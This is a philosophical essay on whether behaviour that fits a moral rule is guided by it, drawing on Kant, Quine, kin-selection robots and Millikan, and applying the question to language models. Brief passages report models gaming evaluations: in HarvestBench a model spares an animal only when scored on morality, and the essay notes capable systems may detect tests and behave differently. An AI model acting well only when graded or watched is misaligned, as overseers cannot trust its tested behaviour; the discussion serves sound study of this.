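# Does classifying behaviour as moral make it moral? Describing and guiding behaviour in evolved and learned agents

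## The difference between fitting a moral rule and being guided by it

Moral philosophers have long distinguished doing what a moral rule requires from doing it because of the rule. The usual example comes from *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, by the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. It describes a merchant who charges everybody the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but Kant denies that this is enough to show that the merchant acts from duty or from principles of honesty, because in a busy trade his own advantage requires the fixed price. Kant also does not suppose that the merchant is fond of his customers.

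David Velleman, writing on Kant, compares the prudent shopkeeper with one who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains solely because morality forbids it. Suppose they run neighbouring shops with the same stock, customers and prices, and their ledgers are identical. An inspector who sees only the ledgers, and judges honest trading by whether all customers pay the same prices, has to pass them both.

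Kant thought the difference also mattered in practice. He called conformity without a moral ground "contingent and precarious", because other motives will produce lawful actions now and then but unlawful ones more often. He also argues that someone who tells the truth out of worry about the consequences has to work out each time what they will be, and will sometimes find that a lie is to their advantage. The prudent shopkeeper has no business reason to be fair to a traveller who knows nobody in town and will never come back, while the honest shopkeeper's reason still applies. But Kant offers no evidence for the "more often", and a prudent shopkeeper in a town full of regular customers might treat them fairly for his whole career.

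### Quine's schoolboys

The distinction has nothing specially moral about it, and the clearest statement of it concerns grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two systems of rules for English. One is old-fashioned and leans on Latin; the other is a streamlined system due to the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. In Denmark the boys at one school learn English from the first system, and the boys at another school learn it from the second. In the end they all sound alike. Quine stipulates that the two systems are extensionally equivalent, which means that they give the same result in every case: any sentence that one grammar allows, the other allows too. (He admits that the real grammars disagree at some points.)

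Both grammars therefore fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides the speech of only half of them. Behaviour fits a rule when the rule truly describes it, whatever caused the behaviour. Guiding, Quine writes, "is a matter of cause and effect". A rule or value guides an agent's behaviour when it is among the causes of that behaviour. The speech of native English speakers also fits both grammars, but neither grammar guides it, apart from some rules left over from school. Even a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit a complicated set of equations that she doesn't need to know.

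"Charge everyone the same" and "charge whatever keeps the customers coming back" agree on every sale in the ledgers, but they are not extensionally equivalent, because they set different prices for the traveller. The two shopkeepers would therefore act differently in some possible sale, even if it never takes place, whereas no further English sentence would distinguish the schoolboys. A shopkeeper who is fair only because he believes that God sees and punishes every overcharge is closer to the schoolboys. As long as he keeps this belief, he will charge the traveller exactly what the honest man would. An observer could distinguish the prudent man from the honest one with a better-chosen sale. This wouldn't work for the God-fearing man, so the observer would have to find out what he believes, or see what he does when he stops believing it.

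Quine held that a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it. The Danish boys meet this condition because they learned their rules in class. Kant's view is similar. He writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to the representation of laws. Both conditions exclude much of what people ordinarily call moral conduct, such as that of a small child who shares her sweets evenly but cannot say why.

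Being able to state the rule is also not enough. The prudent shopkeeper can say "never overcharge a customer" as readily as his neighbour can. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that the leading large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text, can set out all the major systems of moral philosophy well enough to pass a graduate examination. These models easily meet the condition of being able to state the rule, which native speakers fail for the grammar of their own language. Whether a moral rule guides them therefore depends on the causal half of Quine's definition, which asks whether the rule they can state helps cause what they do.

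Quine criticised a position between fitting and guiding, which he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers. On this view, native speakers heed rules that they cannot put into words, and the correct grammar is the one they have implicitly in mind, even if a rival grammar yields the same sentences. Quine asked how anyone could tell which grammar that is. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Speakers' judgements about which strings are good English cannot decide between them, because both grammars predict the same judgements. Asking speakers what the "real" parts of ABC are does not help either, because that question has no clear meaning without the test the linguist is looking for. Quine did allow that other dispositions might count as evidence, such as a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences and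 not others, and he said that clearer criteria could help to convince him. He was asking for evidence that unstated rules guide speakers, and his argument does not prove that such rules never guide anyone.

King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky met the demand, but argues that he did not. The philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of unstated rules provides a more concrete reply, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models. Her toy example is a network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with the word "Paris". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might handle all of them through one shared component, and the answers could be the same either way. Altering the network's internals reveals the difference, because changing the shared component affects every answer about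 the Eiffel Tower at once, whereas changing one memorised link affects only one answer. Budding calls the shared structure tacit knowledge of a rule, and on this account the rule can guide the output even though the network contains no explicit statement of it.

This largely answers Quine's challenge, because it identifies an observation that would favour one of two descriptions that fit the behaviour equally well. But Budding's evidence from real models concerns facts such as the locations of landmarks, and she describes it as preliminary. Philosophers disagree about what more a moral value would need in order to guide an action.

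### Three questions about one label

People who sort behaviour into moral and non-moral often have little more information than the inspector had. Functional classification sorts actions by their effects, or by their role in a system, without reference to the agent's motives. Biologists classify this way when they call an organism's behaviour altruistic because it raises another's reproductive success and lowers the organism's own. Some writers on artificial intelligence propose to do the same. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), a paper on criteria for language models that make morally weighty decisions, argues that nobody has to establish that such a system has genuine moral understanding before putting it to work. It requires only that the system reliably conform to moral expectations, give some account of its decisions, and adjust properly when corrected.

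That may be a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a system. The difficulty is what else people conclude from a pass. If an observer's functional criterion counts an action as moral, does it follow that the act is right, that the agent deserves credit for it, or that the agent has moral values?

Whether an act fits a moral criterion, whether it is right, whether it earns moral credit and whether the agent has moral values are questions that can have different answers. A getaway driver who waits under fire for his accomplices meets the criterion "helps others at a cost to oneself", but he does wrong. A shopkeeper who charges a child the ordinary price out of prudence does right, though on Kant's view he earns no moral credit for it. He may still have moral values that played no part in setting his prices, and might, for example, return a lost purse when nobody is looking.

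Aristotle drew part of this distinction in *The conditions of virtuous action as distinct from artistic production*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that also starts from grammar. A man can write something correctly by chance, or because someone prompts him, without being a grammarian. Aristotle thinks virtue requires more than the knowledge that makes someone a grammarian. An act is just when it is the kind of thing a just man would do, but the man who does it is just only if he knows what he is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. On this account, the shopkeeper's pricing can be just whether or not the shopkeeper is.

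For artificial systems, the question about values is the most contested of the three, and some recent work argues that behaviour can strongly support answering yes. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) holds that an observer may have grounds to credit a system with its own ethics, in a functional sense, once externally imposed rules no longer best explain its moral behaviour. The paper presents this as a point about method and does not claim to prove that a machine could have morality without consciousness or other mental states.

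Howells-Whitaker and Lazar propose a more definite test, based on the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between citizens who act from principles of justice and citizens who comply only while it suits them. They argue that the problem with the second group is that their compliance is fragile. An agent acts from a principle if it keeps to it across the full range of political circumstances, including those in which breaking it would benefit the agent, and a system without any feelings could in principle do that. They add that researchers can test this far more easily on a machine than on a person, although a capable system may detect the test and behave differently.

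The prudent shopkeeper fails this test and the honest one passes. The God-fearing shopkeeper is fair in every sale, so he also passes if the test covers only sales, although he cares only about escaping punishment. He would fail if the test also covered circumstances in which he loses his faith. But an honest man might also give up his honesty if enough of his beliefs changed, so it is unclear how wide a range of circumstances the test should cover. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that, besides conduct, techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings might supply evidence, although they describe this science as still in its infancy. This is roughly the kind of evidence that Davies's account requires.

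### Evolved and learned agents

An observer of the shopkeepers knows that people sometimes act on moral values, and only needs to find out whether a particular shopkeeper did so this time. The observer can't assume the same of other agents. Agents can be evolved, learned or, like human beings, both. An evolved agent is an organism, robot or program whose behaviour has been shaped by selection among variants. A learned agent is a system whose behaviour has been shaped by training, whether on rewards, examples or text.

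In selection, variants whose behaviour succeeds leave more copies. In training, a procedure compares a system's outputs with a target or scores them, then adjusts the system to make better outputs more likely. Both processes have access to a motive only through the behaviour it produces. If two motives lead to the same actions in every situation that arose during selection or training, they earn the same reward. The reward then doesn't favour the moral motive over the other, even though it helps determine which motives the agent ends up with.

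The consequences may appear only when circumstances change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay about how selection shapes the motivations of AI systems, argues that systems that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated their behaviour. The traveller at the prudent man's counter is a small-scale example.

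In *HarvestBench* (2026), language models drive tractors in a simulated delivery task. An animal sometimes stands in the way, and going round it uses extra fuel. Under one briefing, the models are told that their score depends on deliveries, teamwork and whether they act as moral agents. A neutral briefing omits the moral criterion. Under the first briefing, one model wrote that using two extra units of fuel to spare a pig was "the right choice". Under the neutral briefing, the same model called the same pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free" and drove on.

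*HarvestBench* interprets this as pursuit of the score, because in all the quoted passages the models start from the criterion ("a moral agent would...") and apply it to the animal, and never treat the animal as important in itself. That is plausible, though the change in conduct does not prove it. A briefing that mentions morality might also work by drawing attention to the pig, as a reminder can for a decent but distracted person. The comparison does show that this model's concern for the pig, whatever it amounted to, depended on the briefing.

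The choice of training can affect what lies behind good behaviour. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in May 2026 that training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour was often insufficient. One set of interventions reduced misbehaviour on its tests but brought no improvement on separate audits that had played no part in the training. Teaching the model to explain why some actions were better than others worked better, and so did training it on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, even though the stories bore little resemblance to the tests. Explanations are still output, and a model could learn to produce good ones in the way the prudent shopkeeper learned to keep a fixed price. But two kinds of training that both improved behaviour on the tests had different effects outside them, so the behaviour they produced probably had different causes inside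 the model.

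## How observers classify behaviour as moral by its effects

When a vervet monkey sees a predator and calls out, it warns the other monkeys in its group but draws attention to itself. Biologists call this behaviour altruistic. They chose to measure its effects on reproductive fitness, which is the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. They set the threshold at zero, so a call qualifies if it lowers the caller's expected number of offspring at all and raises another monkey's. They also chose the label "altruistic", but a different label would not change which behaviour qualifies.

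Other functional classifications can be divided into the same parts. The inspector of the shopkeepers' ledgers measured prices, required them to be equal, and wrote down "honest". The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders also use a threshold, counting an artificial agent as good if its actions respect it. Altruism is a good model case because biologists have defined its parts unusually exactly and openly leave out motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out that some of the most interesting altruists are insects, which presumably have no conscious thoughts. A sterile worker ant spends her life tending the queen and the larvae, so by the biological definition she is as altruistic as an organism can be.

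### Hamilton's rule

Altruism defined this way looks as if it should not exist. A monkey that keeps quiet hears everyone else's warnings and takes none of the risk, so quiet monkeys should leave more offspring until no callers remain. The biologist William Hamilton published an answer in 1964. Relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. A gene that makes its carriers more likely to help relatives reduces the carriers' own reproduction, but it may gain more copies through the relatives than it loses. Hamilton showed that such a gene spreads when

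*rb* − *c* > 0

Here *c* is the expected number of offspring the altruist loses, and *b* is the expected number the recipient gains. Their relatedness is *r*, which in the simplest version is the probability that the two share a given gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of its own to help a sister, who then raises five more than she would have alone. With *r* = 1/2, *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, *rb* − *c* is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the helping spreads. If the bird does the same for a cousin, *r* is 1/8 and the result is 0.625 − 2 = −1.375, so the helping dies out. Helping the cousin would spread only if the cousin raised more than sixteen extra chicks.

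Both birds are equally altruistic, because each gives up the same amount and helps the recipient by the same amount. Biologists consider relatedness only after classifying the behaviour as altruistic, to work out whether such behaviour will last.

The birds also don't need to know anything about relatedness. If relatives tend to live near each other, a bird that helps its nearest neighbour will usually be helping a relative. Many birds similarly feed whatever chick is in their nest, which cuckoos exploit. Hamilton later pointed out that *r* should stand for something broader than family ties. Altruism can evolve if its beneficiaries are more likely than average to carry the gene for it, whatever the reason, although the reason is usually kinship.

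### Robots that share food

Biologists have often tested Hamilton's rule, but they can rarely do so quantitatively, because they cannot reliably measure how much an altruistic act lowers a wild animal's fitness or raises that of its relatives. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by evolving robots and setting both effects themselves.

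The simulation modelled Alice, a small wheeled robot 2 centimetres wide and 4 centimetres tall. Eight robots foraged for eight food items in a square arena half a metre across. One wall was white and the others were black, and the task was to push food into a strip along the white wall. Each robot had six sensors. Three infrared sensors detected objects up to 3 centimetres away. A fourth was mounted higher and had twice the range, which allowed the robot to tell food from other robots. Two vision sensors detected the colour of the walls.

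A small neural network turned the sensor readings into actions. Each unit multiplied its inputs by the weights of their connections, added the results and converted the total into a number between −1 and 1. The six readings and one constant input went into three of these units, which fed three output units. Two outputs set the speeds of the left and right wheels, and the third determined whether the robot shared any food it delivered. The robot's genome consisted of 33 numbers, which set the network's 33 connection weights.

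If the robot did not share, it scored *c* points for the item. If it shared, it scored nothing and the seven other robots divided *b* points equally. The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. Eight copies of one genome gave *r* = 1, eight random genomes gave *r* = 0, and six copies of one genome plus two unrelated robots gave an *r* of about 0.5.

The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its score, and random mutations changed some of the copied numbers. The experiments ran in a physics simulation, but the researchers had previously found that genomes evolved this way produce similar behaviour in real robots.

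The robots started with random genomes and at first shared about half of the food they delivered. Sharing evolved in every combination where *r* > *c*/*b*, which is another way to write Hamilton's rule. Where *r* was below *c*/*b*, sharing fell almost to zero. Where *r* equalled *c*/*b*, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping, so the average stayed close to one half while individual populations drifted far apart.

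The rule also held even though the robots violated some assumptions biologists usually make when deriving it. One such assumption is that mutations have only small effects. When Waibel and colleagues gave evolved robots a single medium-sized mutation, foraging performance changed by more than a quarter in over 40 per cent of them. But they designed the scoring so that costs and benefits simply added up, which often isn't true in nature.

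### What the network computes

Suppose a group has *r* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *b* = 4. After many generations, a robot pushes a food item up to the white wall. Its sensors register a nearby object and a white surface. The network turns these readings into three numbers, and the third falls in the range that makes the robot share the food. The experimenters' program then adds 4/7 of a point to the score of each of the other seven robots. Since 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, sharing will continue to spread.

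Suppose the experimenters lower *b* to 1.5. The sum becomes −0.25, and sharing will decline over the following generations. But this robot at this wall still gets the same readings and produces the same three numbers, because the points exist only in the experimenters' records and its sensors cannot detect them. The robot also has no information about relatedness, since all the robots look alike and start from random positions, and the network cannot store anything about past encounters. When a robot shares, it does not hand food to another robot, and its third output only determines whose score goes up.

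The word "altruistic" therefore adds nothing to an explanation of how the robot works, because anyone who knows the 33 weights and the sensor readings can already calculate what it will do. The word is useful for predicting what will happen to the population. Altruistic behaviour reduces the fitness of the robots that show it, so it should disappear unless the benefits go mainly to robots with the same genes. The description "turns left at black walls" does not support that prediction. Waibel and colleagues stress that kin selection, the process Hamilton described, requires neither special genes for altruism nor sophisticated cognition. This leaves open whether selection can set a rule for the network to follow.

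In some other evolved robots, the recipient's situation does affect the network. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots that foraged in pairs. Occasionally a robot got stuck and changed from green to blue, which its partner's camera could detect. If the partner came within a centimetre and stayed there, the stuck robot got free five times faster, but the partner lost foraging time. Helping evolved when the partners were clones but not when they were unrelated.

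André and Nolfi then tested the best helpers with a stuck partner they couldn't see. The probability of helping at each time step fell from about 0.15 to 0.04, roughly what chance encounters would produce, so seeing the stuck partner had been one cause of the help. This doesn't mean that the robots cared about their partners, and they could no more sense the reproductive benefit of helping than the food-sharing robots could. But they were responding to another robot's predicament, while the food-sharing robots were responding to a wall. Biologists would call both altruistic, because the label doesn't depend on this difference.

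### Defining morality by its function

Some researchers define morality by its effects. Haidt (2008), in *Morality*, proposes that moral systems are sets of values, practices, institutions and evolved psychological mechanisms that together "suppress or regulate selfishness and make social life possible". Haidt, a psychologist, was reacting to Elliot Turiel's influential definition, which limited morality to judgements about justice, rights and welfare. He thought it reflected the outlook of Western liberals and left out much of what other people consider moral, such as group loyalty, respect for authority and spiritual purity. A definition by function can include these, because a society can also restrain selfishness by binding people into families, guilds and congregations.

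Haidt's definition is meant to help psychologists explain why people mostly manage to live together, and to stop them from overlooking moralities unlike their own. It classifies whole systems, whereas the biological definition of altruism classifies single behaviours. It includes values and psychological mechanisms, but these count as parts of a moral system because of what they accomplish together. Haidt doesn't say how much selfishness a system has to suppress. An efficient tax office suppresses a good deal, so it seems to belong to a society's morality. Many people would find that odd, but the definition offers no clear way to exclude it.

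On a rival account, the function of morality is to promote cooperation. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) uses game theory to distinguish several situations where people can gain by working together or by settling conflicts with little harm. It derives seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from these situations: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Bravery and deference count as cooperative because rivals who display strength or submission can settle a dispute without a damaging fight. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven morally good.

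To test this, Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies and found 761 paragraphs that attached a moral value to one or more of the behaviours. These paragraphs yielded 962 observations, and the value was positive in all but one. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of others.

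This is good evidence against the view that some societies condemn these behaviours in general. It is weaker evidence that all societies value all seven, since the researchers found an average of only 4.4 of the seven per society. They also counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive judgement, which made approval easy to find.

The survey is about what people consider good. Curry had made the larger claim in *Morality as Cooperation* (2016) that morality consists of the solutions humans use for problems of cooperation. The 961 positive observations don't establish this, because people would also praise cooperation if it were only one of several things they valued morally.

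The getaway driver who waits under fire for his accomplices is a difficult case for any theory that identifies morality with cooperation. Curry and colleagues discuss bank robbers, and reply that people condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of some larger form of cooperation. This would explain why people condemn the driver. But it may be hard to decide which form of cooperation is larger without relying on the moral judgements that the theory is supposed to explain.

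Haidt and Curry also disagree about what morality includes. Haidt can count purity rules as moral because they help hold some communities together. Curry and colleagues find no explanation of how purity is connected to cooperation, and predict that purity will not form a moral domain of its own. More careful observation might show whether purity rules make the people who follow them cooperate, but it would not show which function ought to define morality.

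The food-sharing robots fit the first of Curry's seven types because they direct resources to their kin. Even on his theory, this doesn't mean they have a morality. The theory concerns the solutions humans use and what humans consider good, and nothing in the robots' 33 weights amounts to considering anything good.

### How the choice of measurement changes the label

Whether a behaviour counts as altruistic can depend on which effects the observer measures. Couples who adopt a child instead of having their own reduce their biological fitness. The child is usually unrelated to them and they can expect little in return, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts adoption as altruistic in the biological sense. But if the observer measures welfare, a couple who badly wanted a child may have made no sacrifice. Conversely, a woman who gives up a year to nurse a dying friend reduces her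 own welfare and improves her friend's, but if neither of them would have had more children anyway, a biologist would record no change in either woman's fitness.

How observers classify an act also depends on the time span over which they measure its effects. Vampire bats often fail to find a meal, and they die if they go more than a couple of days without food. A bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry member of its group. Over one night, the donor loses food and the recipient gains it. But bats are more likely to share with others that have recently shared with them, so a week later the donor may survive because another bat feeds it. Over the donor's lifetime, sharing might therefore raise its fitness.

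The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours lifetime fitness as the measure of altruism, because behaviour that eventually makes up for its initial loss of fitness can evolve without any special tendency to benefit relatives or other altruists. The disadvantages are that lifetime fitness is hard to estimate and that, by this measure, most models of "reciprocal altruism", the trading of favours over time, are not about altruism.

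Whether an action is costly also depends on what the actor's result is compared with. Imagine an action that gives the actor 10 extra offspring and its partner 20. The actor does better than if it had done nothing, but worse than its partner. The biologist David Sloan Wilson calls this weak altruism. His critics answer that it isn't altruistic, because the actor gains whether or not its partner acts. It has 30 extra offspring instead of 20 if the partner also acts, and 10 instead of none if the partner doesn't. Wilson replies that in every pair where only one acts, the other has more extra offspring, so the behaviour can spread only because pairs containing actors outproduce other pairs. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether to compare the actor with its partner or with what it would have had by not acting.

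In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010), Floreano and Keller describe groups of ten robots that pushed tokens towards a wall. Large tokens took at least two robots to move, and each delivery earned a point for every robot in the group. They call an act cooperation if it raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, and altruism if it raises the recipient's but lowers the helper's. When the arena contained only large tokens, pushing them counted as cooperation, because a robot had no other way to score.

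The researchers then added small tokens, which one robot could push alone for a point of its own, so every robot that worked on a large token was now passing up an easier point. Unrelated robots specialised in the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes this as altruism. A robot pushing a large token might make exactly the same movements in both arenas, but it counts as altruistic only in the one with small tokens.

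These labels are not arbitrary once the observer has decided what to measure, for how long and against which alternative. Whether sharing blood lowers a bat's lifetime fitness is then a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. Disputes arise when people use the same word but make these choices differently, and assume they are disagreeing about the animal.

### Biological and psychological altruism

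An observer who measures a behaviour's effects has not measured its motive, whatever currency, time span or comparison they choose. Psychological altruism means acting from a desire for another's good as an end, not as a means to something else. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that biological and psychological altruism can each occur without the other.

The food-sharing robots and the worker ants are biological altruists without any such desire, and humans can be too. A man might join the army for the pay and the glory, and die childless while his actions save the rest of his unit. His comrades go on to have children because of what he did, even if he never cared about them. Parents are often the opposite. A mother may want her son to flourish for his own sake, but looking after him also increases the number of her offspring who survive. Her care is psychologically altruistic but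 does not reduce her fitness.

People sometimes say that help which evolved by kin selection is "really" selfish because it spreads the helper's genes. Sober and David Sloan Wilson object in *Unto Others* (1998) that "altruistic" would then apply only to behaviour that could not evolve by natural selection. Genes are selfish only in a metaphorical sense, since they don't try to do anything, and an ant presumably has no intentions, selfish or otherwise.

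Sober also argues that evolution could have made people care about others. If children do better when their parents look after them well, and parents who really care do this more reliably than parents who only pretend, then caring parents will leave more descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that any genetically based trait can evolve if it has the right effect on the genes that influence it. A disposition to care about others could be such a trait.

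Sober and Wilson went further and argued, more controversially, that evolutionary considerations support the existence of psychological altruism. Schulz (2011), in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, reports that Stephen Stich found three of their four arguments unconvincing and thought that the fourth left room for egoistic explanations. For example, a father might look after his baby very well at night because he cannot bear the sound of crying. If Stich is right, we can't tell from the good care that evolution favours whether parents ultimately want their children's good or their own relief. But Sober's distinction between biological and psychological altruism holds even if the evolutionary arguments fail, because it only requires that neither kind guarantees the other.

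## How evolution and training produce behaviour that fits a moral rule

Sharing food with clones spread among the evolved robots because it was advantageous. The way a stone falls has no such explanation. The robots' sharing existed because it fitted a pattern, but they didn't know any rule about sharing, unlike the Danish schoolboys, who knew their grammar.

### Trainers and trainees

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, calls such behaviour pattern-governed. It shows a pattern, but not because the agent intends it to. Reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to behave this way and extinguished tendencies to behave otherwise. Sellars compares this with the so-called language of bees, where natural selection produced the pattern without a trainer.

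Human trainers can select on purpose. Sellars discusses how children learn to talk: a small child makes noises that sound like words, and the parents, who know how words work, try to make the noises fit the language. He separates rules about how things ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do, and writes that "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." For example, it ought to be the case that children say "red" when they see something red. The child can't yet understand this rule, but the parents can, and they work out what they ought to do to make the child conform to it.

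The same could happen in a shop. Suppose the honest shopkeeper lets his small daughter serve at the counter. He praises her when she asks for the usual price and corrects her when she asks for more. Before long she charges everyone the same, though she couldn't say why it matters. The rule "charge everyone the same" helps to explain her behaviour because her father had it in mind whenever he corrected her, but so far it has guided only his teaching.

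Sellars's trainee later learns to think about the rules themselves, and can then criticise other people, correct herself and even propose better standards. Most of her behaviour remains pattern-governed. Sellars imagines two men who both say "All men are mortal" and then "No non-mortals are men". Jones infers the second sentence from the first. Smith reasons that he is entitled to the first sentence, that this entitles him to the second, and that he may therefore state it. Only Jones has inferred that no non-mortals are men, since Smith was reasoning about what he was allowed to say.

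Nobody could reason in Smith's way all the time, because his step from one entitlement to the next is itself an inference. Sellars also mentions that it can be correct to feel sorrow for a bereaved person, even though nobody decides to feel it. So if the shopkeeper's daughter grows up to be fair without ever consulting a rule about fairness, that alone doesn't count against her having moral values.

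### The hoverfly's turn

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a puzzle in Wittgenstein that makes it harder to say which rule an agent is following. Suppose a girl has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke calls "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Her dispositions can't make it true that she was adding, because people are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic, and their mistakes aren't part of the rule they mean to follow. A definition of addition in her head can't make it true either, because she would need a further rule for interpreting the definition.

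Millikan (1990) concludes in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that an agent's most basic purposes must be ones it doesn't represent. She distinguishes three ways of conforming to a rule. An agent's behaviour may merely coincide with a rule, as the girl's sums coincide with quus. The agent may purposefully follow a rule it represents, as a cook follows a recipe. Or it may purposefully conform to an unexpressed rule. Millikan explains this unexpressed purpose biologically. Mechanisms of a given kind have survived because of something earlier ones did, and doing that is their purpose. Hearts survived because they pumped blood, so their purpose is to pump blood, not to make a sound.

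Her main example is the male hoverfly, whose chases the biologists Collett and Land described in 1978. He hovers in one spot for much of the day and darts after any passing female, as well as after pebbles, midges and distant birds. If he flew to where he saw the female, she would be gone when he arrived, so he has to head immediately for a place where their paths will meet.

Three regularities make this possible. Females are all about the same size, so he first detects one at a distance of about 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second. He always accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. With these quantities fixed, the correct turn depends only on the angle between the female's image and the centre of his retina, and on how fast the image is moving:

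*turn* = *angle of image* − (*angular velocity* ÷ 10) ± 180°

Suppose the image lies 60° to the right and is moving further right at 100° per second. Count angles to the right as positive. A tenth of 100 is 10, and 60 − 10 = 50. Subtracting 180 gives −130, so he turns 130° to the left and accelerates in a straight line. (Adding 180 would give 230° to the right, which is the same direction.)

If the image hadn't been moving sideways, the result would have been −120°, directly away from the female. This makes sense if she is flying straight at him, because he then sets off in the direction she is already going. The other 10° allow for her sideways movement.

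Millikan chose this example because the fly is so unlikely to consult an inner statement of the rule. The connections between his eyes and his muscles convert a given image into a given turn. Conforming to the rule is still his purpose in her sense, because it helps to explain how virtually all his male ancestors reproduced. Unlike the falling stone, he can therefore succeed or fail. A blind male still has the purpose but can't fulfil it. If a gust of wind happens to turn a male to the right heading, his movement coincides with the rule but shows no competence.

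The fly's history can also favour one of two rules that fit his behaviour equally well, which is the kind of choice Quine found problematic for grammars. Suppose no male had ever met a female whose image moved clockwise at between 500 and 510° per second. A rule under which the male stays where he is in that case, but otherwise chases as usual, would fit every past successful chase. Millikan denies that this is the fly's rule, because the exception contributed nothing to those successes. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, and its being red plays no part in that.

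She would say the same if hoverflies did have a blind spot at those speeds. The rule with the exception would then describe their behaviour more accurately, but she would count the blind spot as a defect they all shared. Her argument assumes, as she acknowledges, that some properties are natural and others are artificial combinations. Someone who rejects that distinction won't accept her conclusion.

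The turning rule is only a means to catching females, which helped the male fly's ancestors to reproduce. Millikan therefore says he has the further purpose "If you see a female, catch it", although he often fails at it. "Dart off after everything of about this size" describes his behaviour far better, but it isn't one of his purposes, because chasing birds didn't help his ancestors to reproduce.

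Biological altruism can fit a moral rule, as when birds feeding a cuckoo chick fit the rule "feed the hungry". But feeding spread among their ancestors because it benefited their own young. On Millikan's account, the purpose of feeding is therefore to benefit their own young, and feeding a cuckoo is a mistake. Selection can give an animal a real standard of success and produce behaviour that fits a moral rule without making that rule the standard.

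An agent can acquire purposes that selection didn't fix in advance. A rat that becomes ill within a few hours of eating something will later refuse anything with the same taste. It won't avoid food that only looks the same, or nesting material it brought home just before falling ill. Millikan argues that a rat that is ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before. The new purpose may not help the rat. An infection might have caused the illness, and a rat that learns to avoid corn this way may starve if there is nothing else to eat.

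Training can also give an animal a purpose that differs from the trainer's. Millikan argues that riding a bicycle is one of a circus poodle's biological purposes, but the dog ultimately rides to get its dinner. The trainer still gets the bicycle act they want. Likewise, the shopkeeper's daughter charges exactly the prices her father hoped for, but she may be doing so for his praise.

### Shaping causes and triggering causes

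The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes, which are easy to confuse in such cases. His *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature triggers this, but the way somebody installed the thermostat explains why the heater comes on instead of the washing machine. Biologists draw a similar distinction between proximate and ultimate causes.

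Someone who asks why the shopkeeper's daughter charged the traveller the usual price could be asking about either kind of cause. The traveller's arrival and whatever went on in the daughter's head triggered her response. Her father's corrections explain why a customer's arrival leads her to ask for the usual price and not a higher one.

Dretske claimed that reasons are structuring causes, which explain why an internal state came to produce a certain movement. On his theory, the state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over the movement because of what it indicates about the world. He meant this to explain how beliefs can matter to behaviour even though events in nerves and muscles trigger every movement.

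Ludwig objects that people who ask for somebody's reasons aren't asking about that person's learning history. Even if you were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you could still explain why he opened the window by saying that he wanted fresh air. A belief can also lead to behaviour that learning never linked it to. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants.

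The example is awkward for Millikan too, because she holds that purposes always come from history. On her view, a hoverfly that came together by chance five minutes ago would have no biological purposes, however well it turned. Some philosophers may accept this conclusion about purposes, but Ludwig seems right about reasons. A man who came into existence this morning with all the honest shopkeeper's beliefs and concerns would refuse to overcharge the traveller for the same reasons as the shopkeeper. A history of selection or training can explain why an agent has certain values, but those values guide an act only if they are active in the agent when it acts.

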